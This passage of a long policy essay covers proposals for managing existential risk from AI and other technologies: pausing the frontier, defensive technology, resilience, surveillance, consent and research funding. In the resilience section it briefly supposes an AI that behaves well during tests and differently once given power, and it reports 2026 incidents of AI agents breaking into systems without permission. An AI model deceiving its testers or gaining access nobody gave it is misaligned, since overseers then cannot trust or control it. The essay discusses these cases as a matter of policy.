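All these figures come from versions of one uncertain model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. But the small effect has a simple explanation, which is that researchers keep using the previous AI model, only slightly worse, while the newest one is held back. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. If all research stopped for 14 days for each generation, the delay would total 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate. A company could also weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough to trigger a wait. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait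 assumes, generously, that the rule covers every improvement.

Competition also limits how much time a pause can gain. If a company two months ahead of its nearest rival stops for a year, the world gains two months at most, because the rival keeps going and reaches the same point two months later than the leader would have. The gain is larger only if the rival slows down too. By the same reasoning, a pause by every American company gains no more than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most in the usual case. That is less than the year or two he hopes for. He would keep restrictions on selling chips to China, which might lengthen the lead, and would also seek an agreement with the Chinese government.

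Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a joint delay by American companies. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact to hold back new models looks a lot like that. A safety motive may not excuse such a pact. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had earlier proposed that whenever a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause related work and notify other developers, who would also pause until they had adequate precautions. Companies that agreed to this privately would risk being sued, but they could safely obey a law that required it.

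AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could order a temporary pause now with very little preparation. The group would then limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, which it prefers to Amodei's plan to block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. Officials can measure computing power much more easily than safety. But such a limit would slow safety research too unless it made an exception, and the exception would give companies a reason to label as much work as possible "safety".

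The deeper disagreement is about how much time people need. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence, so the United States should pause, seek a deal with China, and resume as slowly as it can if China refuses. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's plan, which would put off superintelligence until 2040. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85. The comparison is fair if nobody can tell how close the danger is. Amodei's case depends on researchers being able to tell, which is why he emphasizes what they can learn from current models.

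### Steering

Differential technological development, or getting protective technologies ready first, avoids some of these problems because a single country or charity can start without anyone else's agreement. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a version of it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto. His "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, favours technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as secure software and protection against disease. Buterin likes defences that work without putting anyone in charge, such as the mountains that have long helped the Swiss resist invaders.

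Cleaning indoor air is a good example. Many diseases spread through air that people share indoors, and in a well-mixed room the amount of virus in the air is roughly inversely proportional to how fast something removes it. Suppose each infected person infects R others, and a share *a* of those infections happens in rooms that could have air cleaners. If the cleaners raise the rate of removal from λ₀ to λ₁, the new figure is about

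R′ = R × [(1 − a) + a × λ₀/λ₁]

A new disease might have an R of 2.5, with 80 per cent of infections happening in such rooms, where ventilation replaces the air twice an hour. Filters that clean the air another four times an hour cut R to about 1.2, so the epidemic still grows, but slowly. Equipment equivalent to ten extra air changes an hour, perhaps lamps that kill germs with ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, cuts R to about 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. If only half of the infections in those rooms happen where the equipment is installed, R is still about 1.7. For a disease as contagious as measles, with an R of 15, installing the equipment in all of those rooms still leaves R at 5. The calculation ignores virus that dies or settles by itself, so it somewhat overstates the benefit.

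Air cleaners also work against diseases nobody has identified, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from their installation. The main obstacle is money, because a building's owner pays for the equipment while much of the benefit goes to people whom visitors would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Fewer colds and less flu would repay part of the cost, but governments would probably still have to subsidise the equipment or require it.

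Most protective research is harder to separate from dangerous research. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". The Australians who made the lethal mousepox strain were trying to control pests. A program that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. In such cases, it matters who gets the knowledge first and how quickly they can use it. Steering technology toward protection therefore works best with equipment such as filters, and worst with research whose results anyone can use for either purpose.

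The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether science will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks it probably will if research continues under today's institutions. But he points out that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what people have already built. A virus that could devastate one population might not harm one that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if a working missile shield comes first. This is the best argument for steering research, because the order of discoveries can change how dangerous they are.

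Nielsen also describes "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth. He finds that implausible but takes self-replicating machines more seriously. If such a recipe exists, steering can't help, and people would have to avoid the research that leads to it.

Superintelligence may be in this category, and it isn't obvious which AI research counts as protective. Making AI obedient would reduce the danger of it acting against its makers. Nielsen objects that a perfectly obedient system could still do enormous harm for a dictator or a doomsday cult, so he thinks it matters more how much power the system gives anyone. Buterin has moved somewhat towards pacing for a similar reason. In 2025 he suggested that if stronger measures prove necessary, governments should be able to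 cut the world's AI computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, using chips that stop working unless international bodies renew their permission every week.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for harm from AI instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, a policy they call non-proliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society a great deal, but over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools safely.

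Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting who can build powerful AI, known as non-proliferation, would be hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and that it would make society more fragile. If everyone depended on a few licensed systems, one flaw could affect them all, and fewer independent researchers could look for it. Controls on a model also often don't apply where the harm occurs. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, but an email provider can scan messages for fraud whoever wrote them. They therefore recommend measures such as repairing insecure software, reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers. These are useful even if superintelligence never comes, so governments can justify them without the risk estimates criticised in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

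Resilience is no use after extinction, but good preparation can keep a disaster from going that far. Stores of food, and crops that grow in dim light, could save many of the people who would otherwise starve in a nuclear winter. Software that is hard to break into gives a dangerous AI fewer ways to spread. But unlike a war or a virus, a hostile superintelligence could study people's preparations and look for gaps.

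Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a system would be unlikely to gain control of anything important, because it would first have to prove reliable in less important work, where its faults would show. Engineers make most machines safe this way. The approach fails if an AI can behave well during testing and differently once it has more power, or if it can gain access that nobody gave it. In 2026 AI agents broke into systems without permission, but they did limited damage and people noticed, so the incidents give some support to both sides.

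Resilience is probably the easiest of these methods to justify, because people who disagree about the chance of extinction can still support it. But they will disagree about whether it is enough. Someone who thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence is a serious possibility needs a way to prevent it, and most of the measures on Narayanan and Kapoor's list would at best delay it or give warning.

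### How binding are the measures of late 2026?

On 29 September the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the Trump administration uses for AI in general. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways". Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

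In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also set the minimum standards themselves. The accord may make accidents less likely, but these commitments do not slow the development of more capable models.

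Some AI rules have legal force. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a California law of 2025 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report grave incidents. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled in Congress, though Democrats take control of both houses in January and may pass a bill. A bill would have public support, as 55 per cent of Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September that it would be good to slow AI development. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with that law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but adds that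 liability is not enough on its own, because a company that caused extinction would never have to pay damages.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is weaker than the American accord in that it has no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised to have ways of shutting their systems down, and that the French safety group CeSIA says the agreement lacks teeth. Its signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate". The text published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the agreement.

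Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He cannot compel them, and a treaty would bind only the governments that joined it. An agreement could still start with general promises and add limits later. In 1985, governments signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer that required almost nothing of them, and two years later in Montreal they agreed on cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals.

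## The dangers of management, and who should decide

The measures governments have adopted so far are mostly too weak to threaten anyone's freedom, but some people who fear extinction have considered much stronger ones. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspectors with power over every country. A government that acquired such powers might use them badly and never give them up.

### The urn of inventions

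Bostrom makes the best-known argument for very strong controls in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far by luck, and no technology can be uninvented.

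His example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he didn't know that a bomb would need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. Someone else would soon have had the same idea, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal.

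Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of half of world output for more than a decade, so it need not mean extinction. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

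He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | Source of the danger | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | Anyone can cause mass destruction, and a few people want to | Extremely effective policing |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states gain by doing something catastrophic | Strong global governance |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
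| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth | Even well-coordinated people wrongly think the technology is worth using | More caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

A race to launch superintelligence before it is safe would be type 2a.

### Cameras for everyone

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to ruin civilisation could lie anywhere in a range spanning several factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference only if the number needed falls between the original number and half of it, which is a small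 part of that range.

Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software monitors the recordings and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. A country that refused to install the system would endanger all the others, so a global authority would need the power to require it. The system would also have to exist before anyone needed it, because a blogger might publish instructions for mass destruction without warning. Bostrom suggests keeping it on standby, and admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

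His recommendations are milder. He says the hypothesis gives people a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, but he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" and deliberately says almost nothing about their disadvantages. For now he suggests background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it. But he says that only ubiquitous surveillance could protect the world against type 1 dangers in general.

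*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. It would be unnecessary if, for example, cheap air filters stopped an engineered virus from spreading. Bostrom would agree, since he thinks a vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable. The disagreement is therefore about whether defences will arrive in time.

The more serious doubt is whether screening would be enough. Suppose the software catches 99 per cent of the 8,000 would-be attackers and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people, roughly a hundred for every attacker it caught, and still miss 80 attackers. Civilisation could probably survive if those 80 each destroyed a city, but not if any of them released a virus that killed everyone.

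### When the cure is worse

A world government that oppressed people forever would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Past tyrannies have ended when foreign armies defeated them, when their subjects rebelled, or when a dictator died and his successors eased the repression. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and universal surveillance would make rebellion very hard. Bostrom concedes that it could be "game over for political progress" if a sufficiently bad ideology took hold in such a government.

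The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The Totalitarian Threat*, adds that the subjects of a totalitarian world government would have no freer country to envy. He gave a 5 per cent chance that such a government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. This is a guess, with no better basis than the estimates of extinction risk.

Whether a measure is worth having depends on how much it changes each risk. If a good future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value of the future is

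(1 − e) × (1 − L × t)

where e is the chance of extinction, t is the chance of permanent tyranny if humanity survives, and L is how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. Suppose that t is 2 per cent, and that a surveillance system would cut the risk of extinction by two-fifths. The table shows how high the chance of tyranny could go before the system did more harm than good:

| Tyranny compared with extinction | Extinction risk falls from 10% to 6% | Extinction risk falls from 1% to 0.6% |
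|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Equally bad | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Twice as bad | 4.0% | 2.2% |

If extinction and tyranny are equally bad and the system would raise the chance of tyranny from 2 to 5 per cent, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent should accept the system, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent should reject it. So a person who doubts the forecasts of extinction has good reason to fear strong management more than the technology. Air filters and secure software avoid this problem because they lower the risk of extinction without noticeably raising the risk of tyranny.

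Strong management could also increase the danger of war. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Better surveillance at home might make type 2a dangers worse unless countries also had a reliable way to settle disputes.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, thinks the fear of catastrophe is itself the danger. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who comes to power before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he called Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist", because he thinks they want a world government to stop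 science.

The argument can stand without the theology. Thiel explained it in a 2024 interview, the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*. Two novels from the early twentieth century describe a charming dictator who takes over the world, but neither explains why everyone submits. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons provide the explanation, because people who are frightened enough of Armageddon will accept a ruler who promises "peace and safety". A 1946 film had already presented the choice as "one world or none". He says that stopping AI everywhere would mean monitoring every keystroke, and that a world state would be like East Germany with no escape. He would worry about both Armageddon and world government, but more about world government because he thinks nobody else does.

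Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely. People feared nuclear war for decades after 1946, but governments kept their independence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, points out that countries carry out climate agreements through their own legislatures and courts, and that voters can remove the governments responsible. This is a good answer about existing climate agreements, but it doesn't address Thiel's worry about the global governance Bostrom describes, which could compel a country to comply.

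Fear has increased governments' power at home. After the attacks of September 2001, American intelligence agencies secretly collected phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the programme only in 2015, two years after a leak exposed it. That reversal was made possible by a free press and elections, which a permanent tyranny would not have.

Thiel exaggerates how much surveillance a ban on AI would need today, since inspectors could watch chip factories and large data centres instead of keystrokes. But if better methods let people build superintelligence with far fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch far more people. So his worry becomes more serious the longer a ban lasts, unless researchers use the time to make superintelligence safe.

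Refusing to plan is also dangerous. Bostrom argues that building a careful system with safeguards in calm times might prevent a government from building a worse one in a panic. Such a reaction is plausible after a disaster that kills millions, but rulers could use the same argument to justify almost any new power.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks like "everyone who would constrain his portfolio". He also says that once people call regulators agents of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is good. The second criticism is stronger. Thiel may well have selfish reasons to oppose regulation, but they don't make a world government any less dangerous.

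### Do warnings serve the AI companies?

Critics make a similar accusation against people who warn about AI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball wrote in October 2026 that the industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He was dismayed that so few journalists questioned Coxon's and Hubinger's claims, and he thinks the journalists assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. In his view, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and the danger adds to the myth. The companies also present technical progress as a law of nature, which leaves the public with little to decide.

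Ball is right that building AI does not make anyone an expert on extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". But the industry did not invent the fear. Ball mentions earlier warnings from Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

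Large companies could still benefit from regulation. If a law required audits that cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a company with $10 million would spend all of it. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers. Other rules, such as a limit on computing power or a ban, would cost the leading companies most. So it makes more sense to ask who would pay for a particular rule than to reject every rule that a chief executive supports.

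Another charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, through experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction raised readers' concern about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained greater. This is good evidence about readers, but politicians have limited time and might still neglect one problem for the other.

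Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, make the essential point that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and AI may still kill everyone. How much a warning should change your mind depends on whether the speaker would have given it even if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is on course to kill everyone, and that companies would warn of this with a probability of 90 per cent if it were true and 60 per cent if it were false. Hearing the warning should raise your estimate to about 14 per cent. If a selfish motive would lead them to give the warning just as readily either way, it is evidence of neither danger nor safety, and your estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

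### Who may take the risk?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the field of existential risk is too narrow. They call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". People who hold it add up welfare across everyone who might ever live, give great weight to the distant future, and expect advanced technology to make that future enormously valuable. Few people share all these views, yet the views influence what researchers count as a loss of humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how extinction could happen from the question of what an ideal future would be, and want a wider range of people to take part. Cremer wrote that colleagues had feared the criticism would cost them funding.

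A small and unusual group can still be right, and people can object to being killed without holding a theory of the distant future. The criticism matters more when a policy depends on the group's ideals, as it would if someone defended permanent surveillance by appealing to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives.

Specialists have set acceptable risks for everyone before. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticizes physicists for using personal standards, which the public might not share, to decide what chance of a collider destroying the Earth was acceptable. An early upper limit on that chance for the Brookhaven collider was 2 in a billion per year, which would have meant 12 expected deaths a year among the six billion people then alive.

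In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström argues that building superintelligence requires informed consent. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks may be too much, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Nobody has a way to hold such a vote, and many people live under governments that don't hold free elections. Even if a majority agreed, it would be exposing the minority to a risk of death that the minority had refused. A supporter of Bostrom's surgery comparison might reply that doctors may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, but that patient can't be asked, whereas somebody could at least try to ask humanity.

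Restraint also harms people without their consent. A woman dying of cancer has not agreed to a ban on the AI that might have cured her. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental medicines. They later won seats on committees that planned drug trials, which gave the people who suffered most from delay some say in it.

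Many people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to withhold a rescue, though a ban also stops willing patients from helping themselves. A more practical difference is that legislators can review a pause every year but cannot undo a launch that kills everyone. It therefore seems reasonable to require ordinary democratic approval for a pause with an expiry date, and much broader approval for a launch. If 40 per cent of people want to launch, 40 per cent want a ban and the rest are undecided, the outcome depends on the default, which under Häggström's rule is to wait.

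A ban would also have to meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify restrictions to the people who would lose from them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the belief that superintelligence will be safe is just as controversial, and a company that acts on it puts everyone at risk. Governments already forbid people to keep explosives in a flat, without proving that a particular box will go off, because they can explain how it might. They can likewise point to the break-ins by AI systems in 2026 to explain the danger from AI, though the break-ins support rules on testing and security much better than they support a worldwide ban.

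### What the public wants

Most Americans want caution in developing AI. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5 per cent wanted it developed as fast as possible.

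Partly because the questions differ, these results are more lopsided than those of a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 55 per cent said slowing AI would be good. Gallup's respondents may have been thinking about their personal data, and many people who want proof of safety first would presumably welcome superintelligence if they had that proof. Neither survey's question covered how many years of delay to new medicines people would accept.

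Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the people whose consent Häggström wants. A survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published in 2025, found that 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. But people can want rules against fraud and deepfakes without having any view on extinction. A randomly chosen assembly that spent several weekends hearing both sides would be a better guide, and Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion.

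### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued over whether people should ever give superintelligent AI the power to decide for them. The Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

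According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. All these men are competitors, so each has a reason to make a rival look reckless.

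Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car, but a society could move gradually from one kind of delegation to the other. Officials might let AI allocate hospital beds, then draft budgets, then direct weapons that react too fast for a human commander. After a generation, people might no longer know how to do this work without AI. A superintelligence that suppressed every other threat, which some pessimists hope for, would also in effect be a world government. People could vote to give it that power, but if it never had to give the power back, their children would have no vote.

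## What should be researched first

People who disagree about existential risk should also want different research first.

| Position | What to research first | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People can manage the risk | Safeguards, and ways to check that others use them | Chips that record what they compute, methods for inspecting data centres |
| Somebody will build the technology anyway | Safety methods that are ready in time | Ways to supervise an AI more capable than its supervisors |
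| Progress makes people safer | Defences and faster beneficial science | Air cleaners, quicker vaccines, drugs that slow ageing |
| The danger is unproven | Better evidence | Experiments on whether AI systems behave differently during tests |

All four groups have reason to fund careful testing of AI systems. Sceptics would get evidence about the risks, inevitabilists would learn which failures to prepare for, and supporters of management would learn what rules should require. Techno-optimists might avoid an accident that turned the public against AI. All four should also want secure software and early detection of new diseases, because hackers and natural epidemics do harm every year.

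They are less likely to agree about inspection methods. A techno-optimist may fear that once inspectors can enforce a pause, governments will impose one.

### What a study is worth

Suppose the chance of extinction is either 0.2 or 5 per cent, with equal probability. A policy would halve the risk, but its drawbacks would be as bad as adding one percentage point to that risk. These figures are invented, though in 2022 superforecasters and experts also disagreed widely about AI.

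The policy removes 0.1 points of risk if the risk is low and 2.5 points if it is high, an average of 1.3. After subtracting the policy's cost, which is equivalent to 1 point, acting without study gains 0.3 points on average. People who learn the true risk first will adopt the policy only if the risk is high (5 per cent), when it gains 1.5 points. Half the time they will do nothing, so their average gain is 0.75 points. The study is therefore worth the difference between the two averages, 0.45 points.

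At $10 million a life, that is $45,000 for each American, or about $15 trillion for the country. No research programme would cost nearly that much. Finding a study that can tell the two risks apart is the hard part. A study that gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time would be worth 0.21 points. If it were right only 60 per cent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the policy would still be slightly better than doing nothing even after a reassuring result.

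Studies also take time, and people may already be exposed to the risk. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over ten years, and the policy halves whatever risk remains when it starts and costs the same no matter when it starts. Waiting three years for a perfect answer then gains 0.375 points on average, which is still better than acting at once. Waiting four years gains only 0.25, which is worse. The break-even point is about 3.6 years.

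If the policy's burden is also spread over the ten years, governments can adopt it at once, study the risk, and drop the policy if the risk proves low. With a three-year study, this gains about 0.62 points, compared with 0.53 for waiting and 0.3 for keeping the policy whatever the study finds. So governments often don't have to choose between studying a risk and acting on it, provided they drop policies they no longer need. They seem more likely to drop a testing requirement than a surveillance system.

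### Where the evidence is thinnest

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an official assessment of such risks. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the Act's definition of existential risk, which covers only human extinction and so leaves out permanent tyranny.

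Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, examined AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. The evidence is best for some of the natural dangers. An object about three kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once every ten million years, and a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. There is little evidence about the risk from engineered diseases. For AI, there is little evidence of any kind and little rigorous modelling.

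RAND's team recommended a larger, coordinated programme of federal research to reduce this uncertainty, along with detailed plans for the dangers that have adequate evidence. This is roughly what a sceptic would want. The drawback is that a plan for AI might come last, even though AI is changing fastest. Willis and colleagues listed ways to recover from each of the other five dangers but none for AI, because nobody knows what form an AI catastrophe would take. They added that governments should adapt their planning to uncertainties that research can't remove.

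### Who pays for the research

Most private money for this research now goes to AI. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these figures, as of September 2026:

| Coefficient Giving's grants | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
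|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Protection against biological threats | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the amounts behind these totals are estimates, and the totals count some grants twice.

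Nuclear risk gets far less funding. In January 2026 a consortium of funders granted $5.4 million to 12 projects chosen from nearly 500 applications, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the grants covered only about a twelfth of that amount. The field's largest funder had decided in 2020 to wind down its work there, which halved the money available.

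AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. That count excludes many academics and company researchers who do similar work. At the three main machine-learning conferences, the share of papers about AI safety rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. The most common subject was interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. Only nine of about 2,300 safety papers were about control, which means using an AI safely even if it is trying to misbehave. However, much of the work on control is published outside conferences.

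Money is no longer the main limit on AI safety, at least for Coefficient Giving, which says it lacks staff to assess grants and that the field has more promising projects than people. Money wasn't enough for the Future of Humanity Institute either. Oxford University closed it in April 2024, and the institute says the university faculty it belonged to had stopped it from hiring or raising funds since 2020.

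Governments have begun to pay for their own researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it can test leading models before release. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says both countries' institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

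These sums are small compared with spending on AI itself. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX may invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is about 450 times the $1.85 billion that the funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety. At that rate, the five companies would invest slightly more than the British institute's annual budget every hour.

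The comparison is rough because the $828 billion includes warehouses and rockets as well as data centres, while the $1.85 billion leaves out spending by governments and by the AI companies' own safety teams. Whether safety research needs more money depends on what the extra money would achieve, so a large gap alone doesn't prove that it does. The effect of extra money is also the weakest part of Jones's estimate of ideal spending.

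Much of the money for safety may soon come from the companies that need watching. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to be the second-largest funder in 2026, at about $250 million. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports Berger's forecast that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Safety would get only part of that, and a fall in AI shares would shrink it. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors worried about AI spending. Government funding would be steadier and more independent, though a government that wants to win an AI race also has reasons to play down bad results.

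### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Many of these funders choose between problems using a test popularised by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. They consider how much harm a problem does (scale), how few people already work on it (neglectedness) and how easily more work would reduce it (tractability). The charity's *The case for reducing existential risks* measures scale by expected deaths. With ten billion people alive, a 3 per cent chance of extinction this century means 300 million expected deaths, probably more than diseases of poverty such as malaria will cause.

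The three parts can be multiplied:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

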